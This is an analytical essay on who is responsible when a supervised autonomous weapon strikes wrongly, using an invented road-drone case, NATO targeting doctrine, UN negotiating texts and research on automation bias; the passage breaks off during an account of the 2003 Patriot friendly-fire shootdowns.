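# Who makes the targeting decision when a human supervises an autonomous weapon

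## The question, the terms and a worked case

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Newer systems add image recognition, so they can identify more kinds of target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation found that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that its onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. It is therefore hard to name one person who made the whole targeting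 decision.

The difficulty is sharper when the weapon has a supervisor, meaning a person who watches the system and can stop an attack but need not approve it. A commander decides whether to use the system, and where, when and against what, and the system picks the individual object. The supervisor may have chosen none of the targets, and may have contributed to a given strike only by not stopping it. They are still the obvious person to blame after a bad strike, because they were on duty, the target was on their screen, and they had the means to stop the attack.

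In *'A moral red line'?*, an AFP report carried by Arab News, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that an operator exercises real judgment instead of rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations. She was talking about software that recommends targets, where a human must at least act before anything happens, and a supervisor whose silence counts as consent has even less to do.

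International negotiations have not settled who is responsible for such a strike. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament reported that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, agreed in early September 2026 on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. In November the parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The most relevant sentence is in an earlier draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This excludes the machine but does not settle which person should be responsible.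 The text the group later adopted may also help investigators less than its drafts did, because it no longer mentions predictability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Before activation, someone gives an autonomous weapon system a target profile, a description that the system will compare with what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape, movement or speed. When the readings match the profile, the system makes a nomination, its choice of a particular object to attack, and the attack follows unless something intervenes. The person operating the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) treats this as a consequence of the definition.

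A weapon can count as autonomous even when a human supervises it. The 2023 US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input. A weapon can also count as autonomous when people described the targets beforehand. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair explained the distinction shortly before the group adopted its text in September 2026. If the attackers have themselves determined a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, that is a specific group. If they have set only a category, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The chair added that the test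 is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

A target chosen as a specific group can become a category of targets while the weapon is on its way. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier by reconnaissance. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that the brigade's decision to attack the formation still covers whatever the swarm hits.

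Much of the public argument about military AI concerns software that only recommends targets, rather than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by who makes the decision about a particular target. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance on a general type of target, and the weapon itself selects the particular target. A decision support system gives its output to a user, who interprets it and makes the particular decision. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant therefore attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it.

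The same weapon system can fall into either category, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun note that the human operator of the American Patriot missile system engages the selected target in manual mode, while the system does so independently in "auto-fire" mode. To classify a strike, an investigator therefore has to know which mode the Patriot battery was in when it fired.

### Three arrangements and the "loop"

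A person can relate to an individual attack in three ways, which military and policy writers usually name by the person's place in an imagined loop of decisions. In the table, "veto" means that the supervisor stops a nominated attack.

| Arrangement | Usual label | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each attack | In the loop | No attack takes place |
| A human watches and can veto | On the loop | The attack goes ahead |
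| A human sets the terms and has no further contact | Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead, and no one was in a position to stop it |

The default matters a good deal for questions of blame. If the human falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval stops firing, while one that fires unless vetoed continues. The default also affects what an investigator can infer afterwards. An approval at least shows that a particular person acted at a particular time, whereas the absence of a veto could mean that the supervisor agreed, hesitated, was looking at something else or never saw the nomination.

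The labels are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India observes, and they do not always match practice. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that once the drone has identified a potential target the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. A weapon may also be under less human control than its maker says. Some analysts call the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish firm STM, fully autonomous because of reports that it was used in Libya without a data link between operator and weapon. STM disputes this and states that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

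People can agree that a human was "on the loop" and still mean very different powers. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund, of Umeå University, of what writers on the subject mean by human intervention. Some require only the ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks. Others require enough time to deliberate, and the strictest require direct control at all times. A person with a cancel button and two seconds to use it would meet only the weakest of these requirements.

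Not every military has committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such requirement, although officials often cite one. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, the policy requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security adds that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that the United States described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

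The labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position, but not what the person knew or chose. Someone in the loop may approve a hundred attacks without examining any of them. A commander out of the loop may have defined the area, hours and target profile so narrowly that only one object could fit, and then it seems odd to deny that the commander chose that object.

### The worked case

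The following case is invented and is not based on any real unit, road or strike. Real strikes make poor teaching examples because the public record often does not establish how far humans took part, whereas an invented case can specify every fact. There is a precedent in the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), a collection of realistic scenarios for the use of these weapons from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

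A commander assigns armed drones to guard a road and sets in advance a target profile describing enemy military vehicles, the area where the drones may attack, and the hours when they may do so. Each target nomination appears on a supervisor's screen at a control station, and the supervisor then has 10 seconds to veto it. If the supervisor does not veto it, the attack proceeds.

The watch runs from 06:00 to 18:00. In that time the system classifies 400 vehicles and nominates 200 of them. Of these nominations, 195 are right and five are wrong because the vehicle is civilian. The supervisor vetoes four of the five wrong nominations and none of the right ones. The remaining 196 attacks go ahead, and one of them, at 06:04, destroys a civilian lorry.

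Two other facts are relevant to that attack. The supervisor took over from a colleague at 06:00, and later sections call this transfer of supervision a shift hand-over. Between 06:03 and 06:05, 30 of the day's 200 nominations arrived, an average of one every four seconds, compared with about one every three and a half minutes over the whole watch.

In a variant of the case, jamming cuts the link between the drones and the control station. The drones keep comparing vehicles with the target profile and attacking those that match. No one sees the nominations, so no one can veto them, and an operation that began under a supervisor continues without human contact. The drones behave this way because someone built or configured them to. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting targets that an authorized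 operator had not already chosen if communications failed. That rule applied to weapons whose targets a human selects, so it did not cover drones like these, which select their own.

Three principles of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war, apply to every attack in the case. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. These steps include target verification, which means doing everything feasible to check that the law permits an attack on the target.

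### Five senses of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the lorry may be asking any of five things, and the answers can name different people.

People may want to know who or what caused the lorry's destruction. The candidates include the drone, which fired, the commander, who sent it, the supervisor, who let the 10 seconds run out, and the engineers, who built a classifier that mistook the lorry for a military vehicle. Causing harm does not imply fault, and a machine can cause harm just as a person can.

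Moral blame also depends on what a person knew or ought to have known, and on whether they had a fair chance to act otherwise. A supervisor who was part of the cause may be blameless if nobody could have checked the nomination in the time available. A commander who knew that the target profile tended to misidentify lorries as army trucks, and used it anyway, may be to blame even though they were asleep at 06:04.

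Criminal liability is narrower. A court has to find that a particular person committed a defined offence with the state of mind that the offence requires, and a careless mistake can deserve blame without meeting that standard. Command responsibility is also a form of criminal liability, but it applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. It therefore requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the supervisor made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

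The fifth sense concerns the state whose forces carried out the attack. That state can owe reparation for an unlawful strike even when no individual is guilty of anything.

Official texts tend to mix these senses. One paragraph of the GGE on LAWS draft states that states, parties to the conflict and individuals all remain "responsible and accountable", and the next calls for a responsible chain of human command. The US Department of Defense's summary places a duty of appropriate care on everyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons. That includes the commander and, on a natural reading, the supervisor, but the summary does not divide the duty between them.

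The phrase "responsibility gap" is loose in the same way. It means a harm for which someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for responsibility, so whether there is a gap depends on which conditions we apply. The destruction of the lorry could leave a gap in criminal law, because nobody is guilty of an offence, while the commander still deserves blame for the target profile and the state still owes the lorry's owner compensation.

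## Finding where each part of a targeting decision was made

People made parts of the decision to destroy the lorry beforehand, software made another part at 06:04, and the supervisor let the result stand. An investigator who asks only "who decided?" will probably get one name and miss the others. It is better to list the smaller decisions that led to the strike and record who made each one, when, and on what information. Armed forces already divide targeting this way when they plan, so an investigator can take most of the list from their procedures.

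### How NATO narrows the candidates

NATO forces plan attacks through a six-phase procedure called the joint targeting cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the cycle, drawing on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, narrows the choice of targets before the targeting cycle begins. It approves target sets, which are broad groups such as ground forces, air defences or military supplies, and passes them to the joint force commander, who runs the campaign. Suppose military supplies are among the approved sets, and analysts have found a warehouse they think holds ammunition.

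In phase 1 the commander turns the political aims into military goals and tasks, which determine whether ammunition stores are worth attacking. The warehouse becomes a target in phase 2, target development. Analysts work out what part it plays in the enemy's supply system, which can take months. Staff then vet the intelligence, checking that it is correct and that the warehouse does what the analysts think. At validation they ask whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's goals and what harm it might do to civilians. The commander then decides which validated targets go on a prioritized list, with advice from a board that typically includes lawyers.

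In phase 3, specialists choose a suitable weapon and estimate the collateral damage. In phase 4, the commander assigns the target to a unit, which plans the attack in more detail and carries it out in phase 5. Before firing, the unit must make a positive identification, which means confirming by sight, electronic signals or other means that the object in front of it is the validated target (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In phase 6, staff assess the results, which feed back into phase 1.

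This deliberate process suits targets that staff know about in time. For those that turn up too late, NATO uses dynamic targeting, which compresses the same work into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The "target" step includes the legal assessment and the command approval, in which whoever holds target engagement authority approves an attack on the particular object the force has found. One small team may do all of this within minutes.

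The road watch looks more like dynamic targeting, because the commander chose a type of vehicle rather than a particular one. But the drones do the finding, fixing and tracking, and nobody is assigned to approve attacks. The supervisor has roughly the engagement authority's place in the process, but can only refuse an attack.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, explains that at any moment a force has some targets defined as "enemy vehicle X at location Y" and others defined as "enemy vehicles of a certain type". Under NATO's process, people gather more information about a vehicle of the second kind before anyone attacks it. On the road, the drone's sensors supply that information.

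### Paragraph 25 and the word "identify"

The UN expert group drew much the same line in paragraph 25 of its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026), which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Paragraph 25 characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems, so its drafters had to decide how much human choice takes a weapon out of that class.

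The June draft, which Sari quotes, excluded a weapon when the people behind an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". If "group" could mean every military vehicle on a road, the drones in the worked case would not have counted as autonomous. The chair later suggested inserting "specific" before "group of targets", and one delegation agreed that this might make the text more precise, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair's distinction between a specific group and a category rules out the broad reading. "Enemy military vehicles on this road" is a category, so the drone, not the commander, picked the lorry. The distinction appears only in the automatic transcript, not in an official record.

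Paragraph 25 classifies weapons without assigning blame. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the paragraph as descriptive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft version "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

The negotiations also left behind a trap for investigators. Delegates argued for years over whether identifying a target is a separate function from selecting it. The chair dropped "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari finds at least five meanings of the word in the group's debates:

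- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the particular target a person chose earlier
- matching it to a stored target profile
- drawing up the profile in the first place
- classifying it in law as a military objective

An investigator might read in an after-action report that the system identified the lorry as a military vehicle. The system did detect the lorry and match it to the profile, but nobody had chosen this lorry beforehand, and in law it was never a military objective. "Identified" could mean detecting a target, matching it to a profile, choosing it, or judging it to be a military objective, so the investigator should ask which of these took place and who or what did each one.

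### How much a launch decision settles

Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. She thinks the debate about autonomous weapons gives phase 5 too much weight, because much of it concerns the last few seconds, when the machine picks something and attacks it. People select targets at several earlier points, and by one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. She argues that autonomous technology might weaken human control, or strengthen it by giving people a better picture of the situation.

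Roorda is more definite about which human decision matters most. He says it is the choice to pass the point after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. A sniper makes that choice by pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, the point comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform that hunts for tanks in an area, it comes at launch.

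According to Roorda, whoever makes the central decision should know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they should cancel the mission or plan further, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the time, or limiting the weapon to targets that do not resemble anything civilian nearby. The weapon then does not need to tell soldiers from civilians, because people can ensure a lawful result by choosing where to use it.

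While the link worked, a person could influence the attack on the lorry until the 10 seconds ran out. Under Roorda's definition, which expressly counts not acting, the central decision would then be the supervisor's failure to veto, provided that the supervisor could really have used the veto. This is awkward because the supervisor probably knew less than the commander about most of the five things on Roorda's list. The last person able to stop an attack may be among the worst informed, so a list of decisions needs to record what each person knew as well as their name. When jamming cuts the link, the last chance to intervene comes at that moment, and everything afterwards depends on the earlier choice to send drones that would carry on alone.

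Other writers think a launch decision can settle much less. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini published a legal and ethical case against autonomy in weapons in 2018. In a later book that Sari cites, Amoroso accepts that planners can fix the proportionality calculation in advance only when the weapon flies a deliberate mission and does not loiter. The road drones may attack at any time in a twelve-hour watch, so a commander who studied the road before 06:00 could not know who would be standing next to a particular truck at 15:00.

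Roorda partly answers this, since his list includes possible changes in the situation. But he would narrow the mission until the uncertainty becomes tolerable, and twelve hours on a road that carries both army and civilian traffic is not a narrow mission. He and Ekelhof are right to send investigators back to the planning stage, where they will find decisions they would otherwise miss, but a commander who approves a launch has not necessarily approved each strike.

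### The four elements of target verification

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, offers a more exact way to divide the decision. He starts from the treaty source of the duty, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war. The article places the duty on the people who plan an attack or decide on it. Sari divides it into four elements:

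1. Gathering information about the object and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the object is a military objective that the law allows the force to attack.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the other three steps were about.

Most of Sari's argument depends on individuation. The duty concerns the particular thing that a force attacks, and a correct judgment about a category does not satisfy it. He points out that everyone may agree that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

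In NATO's deliberate cycle, different people perform these elements at different times. For the warehouse, analysts gather the information, other staff test its reliability, and reviewers at validation answer the legal question. But the reviewers work from a folder, perhaps weeks before the attack. Only positive identification confirms that the building is the one in the folder, so Sari concludes that the duty lasts until positive identification. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals support him, since both require a force to keep reassessing a target on its approved list until the attack.

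A mistaken strike does not by itself prove a breach, because the duty requires effort rather than a correct result. Armies differ over how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's requires reasonable certainty. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the risk a misidentification would create.

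The British manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have any discretion in how they carry out the attack. A supervisor with a usable veto seems to have that discretion.

### Two ways of dividing the work

How much of the verification passes to a machine depends on the weapon and how people set it up. Sari examines two configurations, both modelled on Israeli weapons.

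The first is the Harpy, which operators load with a library of hostile radar signals and send to a defined area. It circles there and compares each signal it detects with the library. When it finds a match it dives on the radar, but it aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People complete the legal characterisation before launch, by deciding that radars of these types are military objectives and how certain a match must be. The weapon then gathers the remaining information, assesses the match and selects the particular radar to attack. Sari considers the machine's share of the decision modest, because the hostile signal it detects is the same feature that defines the category of lawful targets.

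His other model is the SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognizes targets from camera images. An operator normally assigns each weapon a particular target, so Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks the ones it finds, and tracks the one it selects until it strikes. People still set the target categories, the required certainty and the priorities. But the weapon relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its individuation is only as reliable as those proxies. Sari adds that if the weapon also adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would be hard to say whether it was applying a human legal judgment or making a new one.

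The road drones are closer to this second configuration. They may identify an army truck by its heat and shape, which can be much the same as a civilian lorry's. Even if the commander is right that enemy military vehicles are lawful targets, a drone could still destroy a lorry through an error of individuation.

An investigator can trace that error further by comparing the lorry's actual features with the target profile. If the lorry fits the profile, the profile was too broad, and the investigator questions the commander who set it. If it doesn't, the software misread its sensor data, and the investigator first questions the engineers and whoever tested the system.

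### Whether verification can be complete before launch

If the lorry was singled out only after launch, the commander cannot have finished verifying it when the drones took off. Sari holds that the same is true of every weapon that selects its own targets. At activation there is no particular object to verify, so nobody can fully meet the duty to verify at that point.

The ICRC disagrees. According to Sari, it holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so beforehand because an autonomous weapon by definition works without human intervention once activated. The user therefore has to ensure at activation that whatever the weapon selects will be a military objective at the time of the strike, throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes.

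Such a forecast is realistic only under tight limits, and the ICRC wants to limit the targets, location and duration of these weapons' use. Its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends restricting them to military objectives "by nature", such as military aircraft and missiles, and prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly.

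Sari replies that if people must make every legal determination before launch, as the ICRC's premises imply, nobody could ever lawfully use an autonomous weapon, because the last determination can't be made until the weapon finds a target. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari prefers to drop the premise that machines may never perform legal assessments. Article 57 binds people, but he reads it as leaving open what instruments they use to comply. Where people could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, he thinks the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. Amoroso would require human involvement in general, which Sari rejects because the delay could sometimes eliminate the whole military advantage.

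The same reasoning affects proportionality. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is around it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The system can send its sensor information to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack.
- The system can make the assessment itself, which he considers beyond current AI.
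- Programmers can make the system break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes the weapon much less useful.

How much the two positions differ depends on where the weapon is used. If a force sends a Harpy over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships carry the radars in its library, the commander can establish before launch that anything the weapon could attack is a lawful target. The ICRC's test is reasonable there, and Sari's point that the duty remains open makes little practical difference.

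For the road, by contrast, the commander could not have established before 06:00 that every match would be a military vehicle, and five of the 200 nominations turned out to be civilian. By the ICRC's test, the failure came at activation, and the commander should have narrowed the profile, the area or the hours, or not launched the drones. On Sari's account, the launch might have been proper. The investigator would then ask who arranged for each vehicle to be checked, whether that check was good enough, and whether a person could have done it better.

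Sari's account of verification is better, because no one can confirm the identity of a lorry that has not yet appeared. But it makes responsibility harder to trace, because it lets a machine carry out part of a duty that only people owe. When the machine makes a mistake, an investigator has to trace it to whoever chose, tested or configured the machine. The ICRC's test is still useful as a warning. If a commander could not have met it when activating the weapon, someone needed to arrange for a reliable check after that, and the investigator should find out whether anyone did.

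### The decisions behind the lorry

The table applies this method to the worked case. Entries read "not given" where the case description doesn't identify anyone. In a real inquiry, the next step would be to identify the missing people.

| Decision | Who made it | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| To allow attacks on military vehicles at all | Not given; in a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council | Before the operation | Political and military aims |
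| To use the drones on this road, within a set area and set hours | Commander | Before the watch | What the commander knew about the traffic and about the drones' performance |
| To treat vehicles that fit the target profile as lawful targets | Commander | Before the watch | A general description of enemy military vehicles, and nothing about this lorry |
| How to build the classifier | Engineers | During development | The data they used to build and test it |
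| How close a match the system needs before it nominates a vehicle | Not given | Before the watch | Not given |
| To allow 10 seconds for a veto and to attack if none comes | Not given | Before the watch | Not given |
| That this lorry fitted the profile | No person; the system's software | Seconds before the attack at 06:04 | Sensor readings |
| Whether an attack at that spot would cause excessive civilian harm | No one, as far as the facts show | No recorded time | None recorded |
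| To let the attack go ahead | Supervisor, by not using the veto | The 10 seconds before the attack | The nomination on the screen, one of 30 that arrived within two minutes |
| In the jamming variant, to keep attacking without a link | Whoever built or configured the drones to do so | Before launch | Not given; nobody saw the later nominations |

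## Checking whether the supervisor was able to decide

The table of decisions about the lorry lists one as the supervisor's, the decision to let the attack go ahead. That entry is provisional, because a supervisor can leave a veto unused without having judged anything. It counts as the supervisor's decision only if the supervisor had enough time, relevant information that did not come from the system, the competence to judge that information, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

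All four conditions must hold at once. A skilled supervisor with only one second cannot decide, and neither can one who has an hour but sees only the system's own assessment. If a condition was missing and the supervisor did not cause that, for example by arriving drunk, an investigator should remove the supervisor's name from that row and ask who arranged the watch this way.

The test is whether the supervisor had the opportunity to decide, so a supervisor who had everything they needed but was looking at their phone passes it and has to answer for the result. The judgment doesn't have to be correct either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized them to fire, they fired on the wrong location,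 and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately took responsibility for the decision. That seems right on these facts, because Ramos had several people's observations to go on and was free to hold fire.

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets a stricter standard. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants the human to be fully aware of the target area at the time of each attack, notice changes there, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate and have a quick way to abort. He also rejects in advance any weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes within a short time, because hurried people suppress doubt and accept what the computer suggests. The four conditions do not rule out all such weapons, since some windows may be long enough for some targets. They also require that the supervisor be able to use the veto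 without suffering for it, which is not on Sharkey's list.

| Condition | What to check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many nominations were open at once, and how long a proper check takes | Nominations overlap, and some expire before anyone looks at them |
| Independent information | What the supervisor could see besides the system's label, and where it came from | The only evidence is the classification itself, or a second source that repeats it |
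| Competence | Whether the supervisor had practised on wrong nominations, and how many they caught | The supervisor follows the drill correctly and still cannot spot a false target |
| Authority | The orders, and what happened to people who vetoed earlier attacks | Supervisors have to defend their vetoes but never their silences |

### Time and attention

An investigator needs to know how much time the supervisor had for the nomination in question and how much time a competent person needs to check one. The official window matches the time the supervisor had only if nominations arrive one at a time. The investigator should measure the time a check takes in trials on the real screen, with people who do not know which nominations are wrong.

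Time is also of little use to a supervisor whose attention has drifted. Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on this in the 1940s, prompted by the Royal Air Force's concern that radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps, and had to report the rare times it jumped twice as far. They missed roughly one in six jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

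*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same difficulty in a weapon crew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In 2004 an American general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect it of them. He bases this on experience and earlier research, and offers no measurements of his own.

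On the road, five wrong nominations in twelve hours is an average of one every two hours and 24 minutes. The other 195 of the 200 nominations are right, which gives the supervisor good reason to relax and makes the wrong ones harder to catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An investigator should therefore note how long the supervisor had been watching and how long it had been since the last wrong nomination, because a supervisor given the same 10 seconds may check less carefully at 17:00 than at 07:00.

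### Information that did not come from the system

If a screen shows only a box marked "military vehicle, 94 per cent", the supervisor can accept the label but cannot check it. Live video from the drone is better because the supervisor can look at it without relying on the software's conclusion, although it comes from the same sensors and so shares their blind spots. A patrol's report that a convoy of food lorries is due at six would be independent of both the sensors and the software.

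*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) shows how people behave when they have nothing to check a robot's advice against. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

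When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, although it had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after a disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance.

Participants could look at the last image for as long as they liked, but more time did not help because the symbol was gone and they could not tell the answer from the image alone. Those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed it (about 49). This suggests that people resist a wrong recommendation better when they have a firm view of their own. The researchers did not intend the task to model real military procedures, and an actual supervisor might have far better evidence than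 the memory of a half-second glimpse.

People do not defer to machines about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received a robot's advice often wrote that they did not trust a computer on moral questions, and none described following the advice blindly. But the study relied on participants' own explanations, and those who had deferred without thinking might not have said so. The road supervisor also has a different task, recognizing a lorry, and someone who distrusts a machine's moral advice may still accept its identification of a vehicle without question.

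### Competence

A competent supervisor can tell a wrong nomination from a right one, given time and evidence, and knows when the system tends to fail. A certificate does not prove that a supervisor can do this. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

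*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) provides the largest body of data on who follows a machine's advice in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured plane. Most then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

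People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the chance of switching was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent among those with the most. Respondents who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

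Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the advice was sometimes correct and following it was then sensible. Respondents also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the road supervisor sees the nomination first. Seeing the nomination first probably makes an independent judgment harder, though the experiment did not test this.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. This is encouraging, but the researchers say they cannot prove that military training was the reason. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey took them about 12 minutes,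 so it is weak evidence of how they would decide many hours into a watch.

Supervisors can also err by overruling a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgment. An investigator should therefore look for records of supervisors overruling a correct machine as well as records of them missing its errors.

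### Authority to refuse

A supervisor with a working veto button may still be afraid to use it. Written orders are the place to start, but they rarely contain a threat. Investigators can learn more by asking who had to explain themselves after a veto, whether commanders compared supervisors by how many attacks they stopped, and what happened to the last person who stopped a legitimate attack. A commander can reasonably ask why an enemy tank got through, but the condition fails when supervisors learn that wrongly vetoing an attack will damage their careers and wrongly allowing one will not.

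Even without any threat from above, a supervisor who wants to avoid blame may prefer to do nothing. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If the supervisor wrongly vetoes a strike, the mistake is visibly theirs, but a wrong strike that they fail to stop looks like the system's doing. None of the experiments described here tests whether fear of blame has this effect, since nobody punished a participant for disagreeing with the robot or the algorithm.

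### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In its automatic mode, Patriot fired unless a human stopped it, so the crew was in roughly the same position as the road supervisor.

The crews were looking for very rare targets. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Yet the operating procedure was largely automatic and the crews were trained to trust the software, which would have been better suited to a heavy missile attack.

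On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. The missile they launched killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

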